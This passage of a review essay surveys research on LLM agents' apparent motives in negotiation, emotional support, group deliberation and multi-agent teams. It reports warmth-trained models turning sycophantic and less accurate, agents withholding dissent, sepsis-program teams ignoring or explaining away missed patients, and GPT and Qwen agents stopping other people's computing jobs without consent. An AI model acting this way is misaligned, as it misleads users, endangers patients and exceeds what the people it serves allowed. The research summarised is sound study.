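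The same calculation for the competition implies that, if failed negotiations earned nothing, the warmest agents should earn about 240 points more than the coldest, given the estimated deal rates and points per deal. The regression estimate is 259, so the advantage of warmth came almost entirely from reaching more deals.

Some of these results are weaker than the summary of the competition suggests. In the chair sale, neither warmth nor dominance had a detectable effect on how much an agent claimed, whether or not failed negotiations were included. The finding that warm agents claim less per deal and dominant agents claim more therefore rests on the lease and the job offer. For dominance, the p-value is given as below 0.01 in the text but only below 0.05 in the regression table. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in any outcome. With so many negotiations,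 even a small advantage is detectable, but knowing an agent's warmth barely helps to predict how any one negotiation will end.

The agents' partners also rated how they felt about each negotiation. They rated the warmest agents about half a point or slightly more above the least warm, and the agents' ratings correlated with people's at 0.54. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, the effect of warmth on these ratings shrank to about 0.02 points or less. The partners seem to have liked getting a deal and cared little about how pleasantly the other agent behaved.

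The best all-round entry had its agent work out its priorities, price limits and partner's likely aims before bargaining, and this preparation accounted for much of the entry's success. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, compared with just under 70 per cent for all agents, and ranked near the top for its own gains and its partners' satisfaction.

The later published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, and its main conclusions are the same.

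### Setting warmth and dominance separately

The competition can't show that warmth itself caused the extra deals, because participants chose their own instructions. One entry, "Loser", told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for warmth, but presumably did badly because of that instruction. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent both to be unpleasant and to bluff about walking away, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

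Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a way round this problem in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. A researcher would set an agent's warmth and dominance directly, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and change one while holding the other constant. Five settings for each would give 25 kinds of agent and 625 pairings of buyer and seller, far more than anyone could test with human volunteers. The researcher would then use people's ratings or the agent's language to check whether it behaved as warmly as its setting required.

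In their proposal, which contains no experiment of its own, Vaccaro and Curhan explain why a finer test is needed. In one experiment with people, a warm style led to worse prices. In another, showing positive emotion helped close deals and win concessions. Anger won concessions only from opponents who had poor alternatives. Each experiment compared a few broad styles in one kind of negotiation, so warmth might help only up to a point, or only when there is more than a price to settle.

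They also expect agents to keep to their settings better than people do, even against a hostile partner. If so, the method would suit the question about task goals. A researcher could give an agent the same settings for a negotiation and for small talk, and any difference in the warmth observers saw would come from the task. But Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the steps on the scale may not be equal. Going from 60 to 70 might change an agent more than going from 70 to 80, and the size of the change could depend on the model and the situation.

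### Personality traits in simulated bargaining

Experiments that assign a personality or an emotion to an agent avoid the problem of self-chosen instructions. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025) varied Big Five traits in 8,686 conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents haggling over ten second-hand items. A judge rated the agents on the *SOTOPIA* scales.

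Agreeableness and extraversion mattered most. The judge gave agents high in these traits better scores for reaching their goals, but the traits had no significant effect on the scales for the relationship or for financial benefit.

Cohen and colleagues also ran 1,280 negotiations in which GPT-4o played both an AI hiring manager and a human job candidate. This time, every gain for one side was a loss for the other. Candidates prompted to be high in agreeableness and extraversion still used more joyful and less angry language, and they rated the hiring manager more highly afterwards.

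Extraversion is hard to interpret as evidence of assertiveness. Extraverted candidates used more words such as "probably", while dominant agents in the MIT competition hedged less. Under Schultheiss's formula, these differences would shift the estimated power motive in opposite directions.

### Bargaining with an assigned emotion

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions instead. A buyer and a seller, each with one of five emotions or none, bargained over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. The researchers ran the 36 resulting combinations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

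The table shows the results by the buyer's emotion, averaged over the models. "No decision" means the conversation reached the maximum number of turns. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the discount, which gives the buyer's average saving per attempt.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer refused | No decision | Discount when there was a deal | Average saving per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
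| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% | 2.9% |

The deal rates are low partly by design, because in half the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and the agents should not have reached a deal. If we counted only the other half, the rates would be roughly twice as high, or nearly 60 per cent for happy buyers.

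Luca and colleagues stress that happy buyers got more deals but worse prices than fearful ones. The MIT competition showed the same trade-off, and in both cases the higher deal rate outweighed the worse prices. But compared with buyers that had no assigned emotion, happy buyers reached almost twice as many deals and also got a slightly larger discount.

The prompts also told happy agents to keep a cooperative tone and angry ones to respond firmly, so this advice, rather than the emotion, could explain the results. But when the researchers removed the advice and left only the name of the emotion, angry buyers still agreed in only about 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 29 per cent for happy buyers.

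Anger therefore ruined these negotiations, although Claude's angry buyers and sellers in the refund dispute always settled. The rules may explain much of the difference. In the refund dispute, an agent had to walk away explicitly. In these negotiations, a separate model classified each of the buyer's messages as an acceptance, a refusal or a counter-offer, and it may have taken an angry message for a final refusal when the buyer would have kept talking. Luca and colleagues also told their agents to be angry throughout, while the agents in the refund dispute could calm down as the other side gave way.

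Sellers lowered their prices fastest when facing an angry buyer, by an average of 12.7 per cent of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5 per cent for a happy one. But conversations with angry buyers were less than half as long, which raises the average if sellers make their largest concessions early. The concessions also did not help buyers who then refused to buy. Angry sellers cut their prices faster than happy ones too (11.8 per cent per round against 3.7), even though their instructions told them to resist requests for discounts.

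### More than one motive

The power label does little to predict whether agents will settle. It fits both the refund dispute and supply-chain negotiations, since each task consists of getting the other side to accept one's terms. Yet Han and colleagues' agents rarely settled the refund dispute, while *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports agreement in 98.9 per cent of supply-chain negotiations. The supply-chain agents were slow to settle, taking about three rounds on average where an ideally rational pair needed 1.25.

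The evidence on how hard agents push is also mixed. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models, including in situations where one side had more leverage. People adapted to the strength of their position, while the models made extreme demands regardless. Vaccaro and Curhan summarise another comparison, in which language models made cautious offers that their partners usually accepted, while people held out for more and were refused more often. Atkinson's formula suggests that models driven by a power motive would push differently when their chance of success changed. Making extreme demands regardless of leverage looks more like a habit of opening high than a power motive.

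Negotiation also seems to involve more than getting one's way. The MIT competition judged agents on what they claimed for themselves, what both sides gained together, how their partners felt afterwards and how quickly they finished. In McClelland's terms, claiming value fits power, a satisfied partner fits affiliation, and finding a solution better for both sides could count as achievement. Participants who wanted to win therefore had reasons to write instructions that served all three motives.

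Warmth helps an agent even when only its own points count, because it can't make a deal without its partner's consent. Warm agents do earn fewer points per deal, which fits Langner and Winter's finding that affiliation imagery in diplomatic documents went with concessions.

This warmth may be only a tool. "Mr. Nice Guy" thanked people in order to get a table for free, and the Diplomacy player who admitted a betrayal wanted Russia's armies to move. The power motive allows for influence through charm, so warm agents can succeed at a power task and still be motivated by power. Their success does refute the assumption that such a task calls for coldness. Warmth is therefore a poor way to tell which motive an agent has, since an agent seeking influence and one seeking friendship would both have reason to be pleasant until the deal is done.

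It is uncertain how well these results describe newer models. The competition used only GPT-4o-mini, and the models that Kwon, Li, Cohen, Luca and their colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The two broader comparisons also disagree about whether better models negotiate better. *LLM Rationalis?* found that they did not, while *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models secured more of the available value and accepted fewer contracts that left them worse off. The benefit of a friendly buyer is the result most likely to hold for newer models, since it appeared in all five models that Luca and colleagues tested.

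A researcher could find out whether an agent's warmth is only a tool by seeing how it behaves when warmth can no longer gain it anything. Suppose the seller has already paid the refund and can't take it back, and the buyer has one more message to write. A buyer that was friendly only to get the money has no reason to stay friendly, while one that values good relations might still thank the seller or ask about the shop.

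## Small talk and emotional support

An agent that makes small talk or comforts someone is not negotiating for anything, such as a refund, so its warmth is less likely to be a bargaining tool. But these tasks call for warmth, so an agent that sounds warm may only be following its instructions.

There is little direct evidence that agents become warmer when they have to keep someone company. Han and colleagues' agents used positive words at the same rate when comforting a partner as when disputing a refund, although a language-model judge found the tone of the comforting conversations more pleasant. The larger evaluations of support measure how supportive an agent seems, but they don't compare the same agent across tasks, so they can't show whether the task made it warmer.

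### Company and comfort

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared small talk with more personal conversation. For 15 minutes online, 492 students each took turns with an unfamiliar partner of the same gender to answer questions from a procedure that psychologists use to create closeness quickly. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got "deep-talk" questions about things like treasured memories. The team had collected the partner's answers beforehand, some from students in a laboratory and others from Google's PaLM 2, a language model that invented six student characters and answered as each of them.

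When participants believed they were talking to a person, the model's answers made them feel closer to their partner than human answers did. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* notes that this happened only in deep talk. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the effect to self-disclosure, which they measured by counting words about the self, emotions and social life. Participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but still felt some closeness.

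PaLM 2 had made up its memories and could not react to what participants wrote. People can evidently feel close to a partner that does not respond to them, so their feelings are weak evidence of the partner's motives. The comparison with humans also has a weakness, because the researchers asked the human writers to answer each question within 90 seconds, which may have limited how much they disclosed.

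In both small talk and deep talk, people tell each other something and may come to like each other, which is the incentive for affiliation. In emotional support, one side needs help and may have no interest in the supporter. The supporter's reward could be the other person's relief, which fits care better than affiliation, or the satisfaction of having changed how someone feels, which fits power. Schultheiss reports that McClelland found the power motive was associated with sharing and giving in mature people.

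Supporters with different motives would behave differently if the person they were trying to help kept refusing. One who wanted to be liked might pull back, one who cared about the person might stay and listen, and one who wanted to have an impact might press harder with advice. Labelling both small talk and support as affiliation hides these differences, which matter most when support goes badly.

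### How researchers test support

Most tests begin with a distressed speaker, called the seeker, who may be a person or a language model playing one. The agent writes either one reply or its side of a whole conversation. People or another model then rate the result.

| Method | What researchers learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Readers choose between two possible next replies | Which reply sounds more supportive | Whether it would have helped the seeker, and what would have happened next |
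| A model rates a whole conversation with a simulated seeker | Whether the agent adapts over several turns | Whether a real person would have reacted in the same way |
| The person in the conversation reports closeness or mood | How the conversation affected that person | Whether the agent's advice was sound, and why it was warm |

*HEART* (2026), by researchers at three universities and Hippocratic AI, a health-care AI company, compares language models with human supporters. The researchers took 300 unfinished support conversations and had 16 models and a pool of 12 people write the next reply, with three of the people replying to each conversation. Other people then compared pairs of replies without knowing who or what had written them.

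The raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the human's in 35.8 per cent, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the models won about 57 per cent of comparisons. In the overall ranking, eight of the 16 models placed above the best human supporter. GPT-5 came first and Polaris 4.0 second. Polaris is Hippocratic AI's own model, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

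The people used a wider range of strategies than the models, which relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The people also reframed the problem and changed their tone as the seeker's mood changed. In the 20 conversations where the seeker was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help, people more often set a boundary or openly acknowledged the tension, while models tended to repeat their reassurance. The leading models only matched the average human in these conversations, though they had done better elsewhere. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the models' advantage comes from a steady, pleasant manner that works best with a cooperative seeker.

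*HEART* also tested models as judges. They agreed with people in 78.7 per cent of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with one another (79.5 per cent). In ambiguous cases, agreement fell to 61.3 per cent. When models and people disagreed, the models were more likely to favour warm but generic replies. Studies that use a model as the judge may therefore give too much credit for warmth.

### Seekers who refuse help

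In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used whole conversations in Chinese to test how a supporter recovers after the seeker rejects a reply, which rating single replies can't show. They first asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients and talk to existing systems. The counsellors complained that many systems offered a little empathy and then gave advice before finding out enough about the problem. They also said that some systems sided so strongly with the client that they could reinforce a one-sided view.

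The team then built a simulated seeker that could be curt, secretive or resistant. It tested 17 systems with this seeker and a more cooperative one, using 50 personal situations and conversations of up to 20 turns. Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored the conversations from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the systems. The scores for the cooperative seeker were calculated from the percentage drops that Yang and colleagues report. SoulChat2.0 was built specifically for emotional support.

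| System | Empathy: cooperative → difficult | Seeker's engagement: cooperative → difficult | Mood improvement: cooperative → difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 4.9 → 1.8 | 4.9 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 → 2.9 | 4.9 → 1.7 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 → 2.1 | 3.6 → 1.2 | 3.4 → 1.1 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 4.4 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 1.1 | 3.2 → 1.0 |

With a cooperative seeker, the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. Tests with the difficult seeker distinguish them better, but the low mood scores are partly a result of the test's design. On each turn, the program had a 30 per cent chance of worsening the seeker's mood, whatever the supporter had written. Over ten turns, a supporter could expect three such setbacks and had about a 3 per cent chance of avoiding them all. The differences between systems are therefore more informative than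 the scores themselves.

GPT-5.4, which did best overall, changed its approach when a seeker rejected it. In one conversation the seeker dismissed its opening question and asked for concrete help, which it gave. When the seeker said the suggested words would never persuade their mother, GPT-5.4 stopped adding advice and talked about setting boundaries instead. EmoLLM, a specialised support model, kept recommending patience, relaxation and better communication after the seeker had called such advice impractical. A coder using Winter's manual might find more power than affiliation in such unwanted advice.

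### What warmth training does to accuracy

People high in affiliation make concessions to those whose goodwill matters to them. A warm agent that does the same may concede on facts as well as on prices. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) looked for this in five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

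The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more mistakes, and how many more depended on what else the user had written.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
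| The question, with a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), by Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that warmth training raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase on plain questions was smaller, but the models still made about 60 per cent more errors than before. In one example, most models call the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

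Warm models also affirmed users more often in personal-advice scenarios where they should not have, though Ibrahim and colleagues describe this evidence as early. Researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for a model protecting a user's self-image instead of being candid. The counsellors who worked with Yang's team similarly worried about systems that sided with their clients.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Instructing the models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be.

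### A reply on the cause of the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the loss in accuracy. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Averaged over the three models and the tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medical knowledge, accuracy fell by 5.9 points with warm replies and 6.3 points with the original ones, so on these figures warmth did not add to the loss.

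Both results may be right. Shi's team trained only small models, while Ibrahim's cold-style test used larger ones. In the earlier study, the smallest model, Llama-8b, was also the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training, so almost any retraining may harm small models. Nobody has yet trained the larger models on the unchanged replies. That would be a more direct test than a cold rewrite, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy.

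The reply also does little to weaken the finding about false beliefs. In Shi and colleagues' test of agreement with users, the three original models resisted the user's view in only about 4 to 6 per cent of cases, so warmth could hardly make them more agreeable.

Some of the reply's own results count against warmth. The team trained models on a second, smaller data set in which the responses were either warm throughout or varied in tone to suit the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm where the user might want agreement. They tested honesty by checking whether a model under pressure would contradict its stated beliefs. The models trained to be warm throughout scored lower than those trained on the varied tone (0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, 0.22 against 0.51 for Qwen and 0.55 against 0.62 for DeepSeek). In the larger data set, however, models trained on warm responses had scored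 higher on honesty than those trained on unchanged ones, so the effect of warmth depends on the comparison.

Instructions can also limit how much accuracy a model loses by being warm. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in everything, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 73 to 62 per cent. When they asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts, it got its best score on that test. A sad or desperate message can lower accuracy even without warmth training. Adding emotional wording to medical questions reduced the original Llama model's accuracy from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

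A model could behave this way without an affiliation motive. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, and that models trained on such text learn the two habits together.

### The withdrawal side of affiliation

People high in affiliation also keep their distance from those who disagree with them. According to Schultheiss, they avoid eye contact with people who seem hostile and are less willing to work with someone whose opinions are very different. They may even move their own opinions further from that person's. An agent's warmth does not amount to an affiliation pattern unless the agent also shows something like this.

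The warm models in Ibrahim's study did almost the reverse, moving towards the user's mistaken opinion. Warmth added about as many errors when the user was angry or expressed closeness to the model as when the user only asked the question. The experiment was not about affiliation, but a person who concedes mainly to friends would probably have treated these users differently.

A direct test of affiliation would have an agent chat with two partners, one who shares its opinions and one who rejects them, and then let it choose whom to talk to next. An affiliative agent should be warm to the first and cool to the second, while a merely polite agent would be warm to both. No study of small talk or emotional support appears to have run this test.

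*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents on a social network tended to follow others who posted similar things, but this doesn't show that they withdrew from those who were different. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents left out of a ball game reported a weaker sense of belonging on a questionnaire. Their designers had given them a module for reflecting on how others saw them. Because the experiment relied on a questionnaire, we don't know whether the agents would have avoided the players who excluded them.

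Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, measured withdrawal in a game about sharing points. Agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names and played ten rounds. In a scripted continuation, two members of an agent's own group then mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. On 12 of 15 OpenAI models, the agent afterwards gave far less even to members who had not taken part. Most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving them to another group. When agents could give up 3 points to change groups, 92 to 100 per cent did so on 14 of the models. Without the mistreatment, none did so on 13 of them.

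This looks much like the withdrawal that psychologists describe. Attachment to the group also recovered most when other members publicly reprimanded the offenders, and less when the offenders apologised or returned the points. A person afraid of rejection might well react the same way.

Chen proposes that agents copy the behaviour they have seen in their group. When a scripted history showed everyone sharing equally, agents hardly favoured their own group, and when it showed their group favouring the other one, they favoured the other group too. An agent learns from a reprimand that the group does not accept mistreatment. Self-interest could also explain why an agent leaves a group that treats it badly. Chen did not compare agents high and low in affiliation, and no partner in the game merely disagreed with an agent or turned down its friendship.

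Models can also leave a conversation. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (*The LLM Has Left The Chat*, 2025) gave models a way to end conversations and estimated that they would leave between 0.06 and 7 per cent of real ones, depending on the model and the method. Abusive users were one cause, but the team's benchmark for comparing models omits them because it consists of single messages, most of which are harmful requests. Rules can also shape when models leave. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, with instructions to use it only as a last resort and never when a user might be in a mental-health crisis.

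The reasons that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave for leaving conversations do not fit the affiliation motive very well. It left some after a user had correctly pointed out a mistake, saying it no longer trusted itself to be accurate. That sounds more like a response to failing at a task than to being rejected by a friend. It also left when the subject was too emotional for it, which could include writer's block. Someone with a strong affiliation motive might well leave an abusive user, but would have no obvious reason to leave one who wanted help with writing.

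## Joint problem solving

Han and colleagues' agents usually agreed on a ranking of artworks, but nobody measured how good the rankings were. It is therefore unclear whether the agents cooperated to produce a good ranking, as an achievement motive would require, or only to reach agreement.

Suppose two agents have to choose one of three buildings for a clinic. Both know that A is the cheapest, B costs slightly more and C is the most expensive. Only the first agent knows that A floods, so it prefers B. Only the second knows that B's lease ends next year, so it prefers A. If either agent concedes, they quickly agree on an unsuitable building. They will choose C only if they disagree long enough to explain their reasons. The quick agreement would still score as more cooperative on the usual measures, which are agreement and concession.

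### Hidden information

In a task that psychologists call a hidden profile, everyone in the group knows certain facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also knows facts that nobody else has. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments with people, in which groups talked much more about the facts they all knew and found the right answer less often than when every member had all the facts.

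Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places to shelter. All of them know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

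Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent with full information. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent with full information. Discussion therefore closed about 54 per cent of the gap to full-information accuracy for people and 31 per cent for the model.

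The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difficulty was getting each agent to mention the facts that only it had. The next table shows how different instructions affected GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that people also tried.

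| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard discussion | 23.3% |
| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Others may have different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| One agent in four must dissent | 49.2% |

Telling agents to be cooperative made almost no difference to their accuracy. A single dissenter doubled it, although with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. A short procedure worked more consistently. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then weighed the evidence before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80 per cent and that of two Gemini models to more than 70 per cent.

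Agents could settle on the wrong option even if they have no wish to get along, because facts they all know have more chances to come up. If each of four agents has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, at least one will mention a fact known to all four 76 per cent of the time, while a fact known to only one agent will come up 30 per cent of the time.

### When the team values agreement

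In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions about what a team valued and kept the problem the same. Five agents on a hiring panel discussed two candidates for three rounds, and each could reveal one private finding per round. In one version, the researchers asked the agents to be honest and told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In another, they told the agents that the team valued agreement and that they would be evaluated partly on cohesion. A third version had no such instruction.

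The researchers also asked each agent for a private answer in every round. They used these answers to estimate how often an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority repeated the majority's answer in public (the withholding rate, c), and how often its private answer then changed to match the majority's (a). A third quantity, γ, is the net rate at which agents facing dissent move from the wrong answer to the right one.

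Suppose almost everyone starts out wrong. Agents that voice the right answer win others over at a rate of (1 − c)γ, while agents that withhold it adopt the majority's view at a rate of ca. The correct minority grows only if the first rate is higher, which means that c must be below a critical value:

critical withholding rate = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 30 per cent of the time, the two rates are 0.42 and 0.15, and the right answer spreads. If they withhold it 80 per cent of the time, the rates are 0.12 and 0.40, and the right answer dies out.

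Across nine models, agents withheld dissent more when the instructions put more weight on agreement. Discussion improved accuracy less as withholding rose relative to the critical value. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical test, but was unclear on questions that required combining several documents. In a follow-up with four models, Mansuri and colleagues replaced every public answer with the majority's, and the benefit of discussion almost vanished. This is good evidence that withholding dissent is part of the reason discussion helps less.

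This is weaker evidence that agents want agreement. The cohesion instruction told them to defer unless they were certain the group was wrong, so they may simply have obeyed. Three of the four models in the follow-up also gave much the same answers in private as in public, whereas someone who goes along with a group to keep the peace may well disagree with it in private.

Models that reason before answering had the further problem that they tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. They withheld dissent less often than other models, but the rate at which they did so stayed above their critical rate even under the honesty instruction, because their private answers moved so readily to the majority. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested.

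### Compromise with an expert

A ranking task with a known best order tests more directly whether agents put the result before agreement. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tasks from research on human teams. The team imagines it has survived a yacht fire or a crash on the Moon, and ranks 15 items by usefulness. Its error is the distance between its ranking and one supplied by experts, calculated in the same way as Han and colleagues' measure of concessions.

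Teams of four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both, discussed the rankings for four rounds. One agent in each team knew the experts' reasoning. Even when the researchers told the team which agent that was, the team's error was 82 per cent higher than that agent's on the Moon task and 59 per cent higher on the yacht task. Human teams usually match their expert member once they know who it is.

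The transcripts suggest that compromising with the expert hurt teams' results. In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated suits. Another agent then proposed a compromise that moved the unit up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert on the Moon task (a correlation of 0.55) and on a task about student elections (0.69), while teams that deferred to the expert did better. The tendency was the same on the yacht task, but there it could be due to chance.

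When one agent tried to sabotage the ranking, the team's result hardly suffered, perhaps because this readiness to compromise also diluted the saboteur's opinion.

Pappu and colleagues also report that, on five academic tests, teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 6 to 41 per cent below an ideal team that always follows whichever member is right. This is a stricter standard than the best single model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, the team scored 28 per cent, the best single model 29 per cent and the ideal team 47.5 per cent. The evidence that compromise ruins good answers is therefore strongest for the older, smaller models in the ranking tasks.

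### Teams that divide the work

Many agent teams split a job into parts instead of debating one answer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

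No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

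Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, so they noticed less often that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. When the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance.

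That explanation is plausible but not certain. Another Claude model identified these behaviours in the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out, although it was instructed to rely only on quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in safety score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
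| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 |

Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. Naming a safety lead helped, though unevenly for two models, and adding the written specification made the result more dependable. The lead could change any part of the program, but the other programmers were each assigned one part, so an agent that leaves a fault in someone else's module may be following its instructions sensibly.

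Programs with higher safety scores also had higher costs, so the teams' programs were not worse by every standard. Sharing a goal did not make the agents take responsibility for the whole result, but the experiment doesn't show that they cared less about doing well.

### One agent for each person

The programmers worked for the same client, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different person and all of them drew on one limited resource. Across 77 scenarios, the study compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could send messages.

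| Shared resource | What counts as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

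In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did.

A single agent has everyone's requests in front of it and nobody to persuade, so these gaps don't measure unwillingness to cooperate. Some failures had more mundane causes. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the meal and trip task, agents often placed the order before reading their messages. When the researchers reran failed conversations and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

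Consideration for others sometimes conflicted with the group's result. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that leaves others' jobs alone is easier to get along with, but the budget may then go to less important work.

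Better instructions could also outweigh the disadvantage of having many agents. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results. The agents could already do the work but had needed to be told what to prioritise.

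### Judging a partner's warmth and competence

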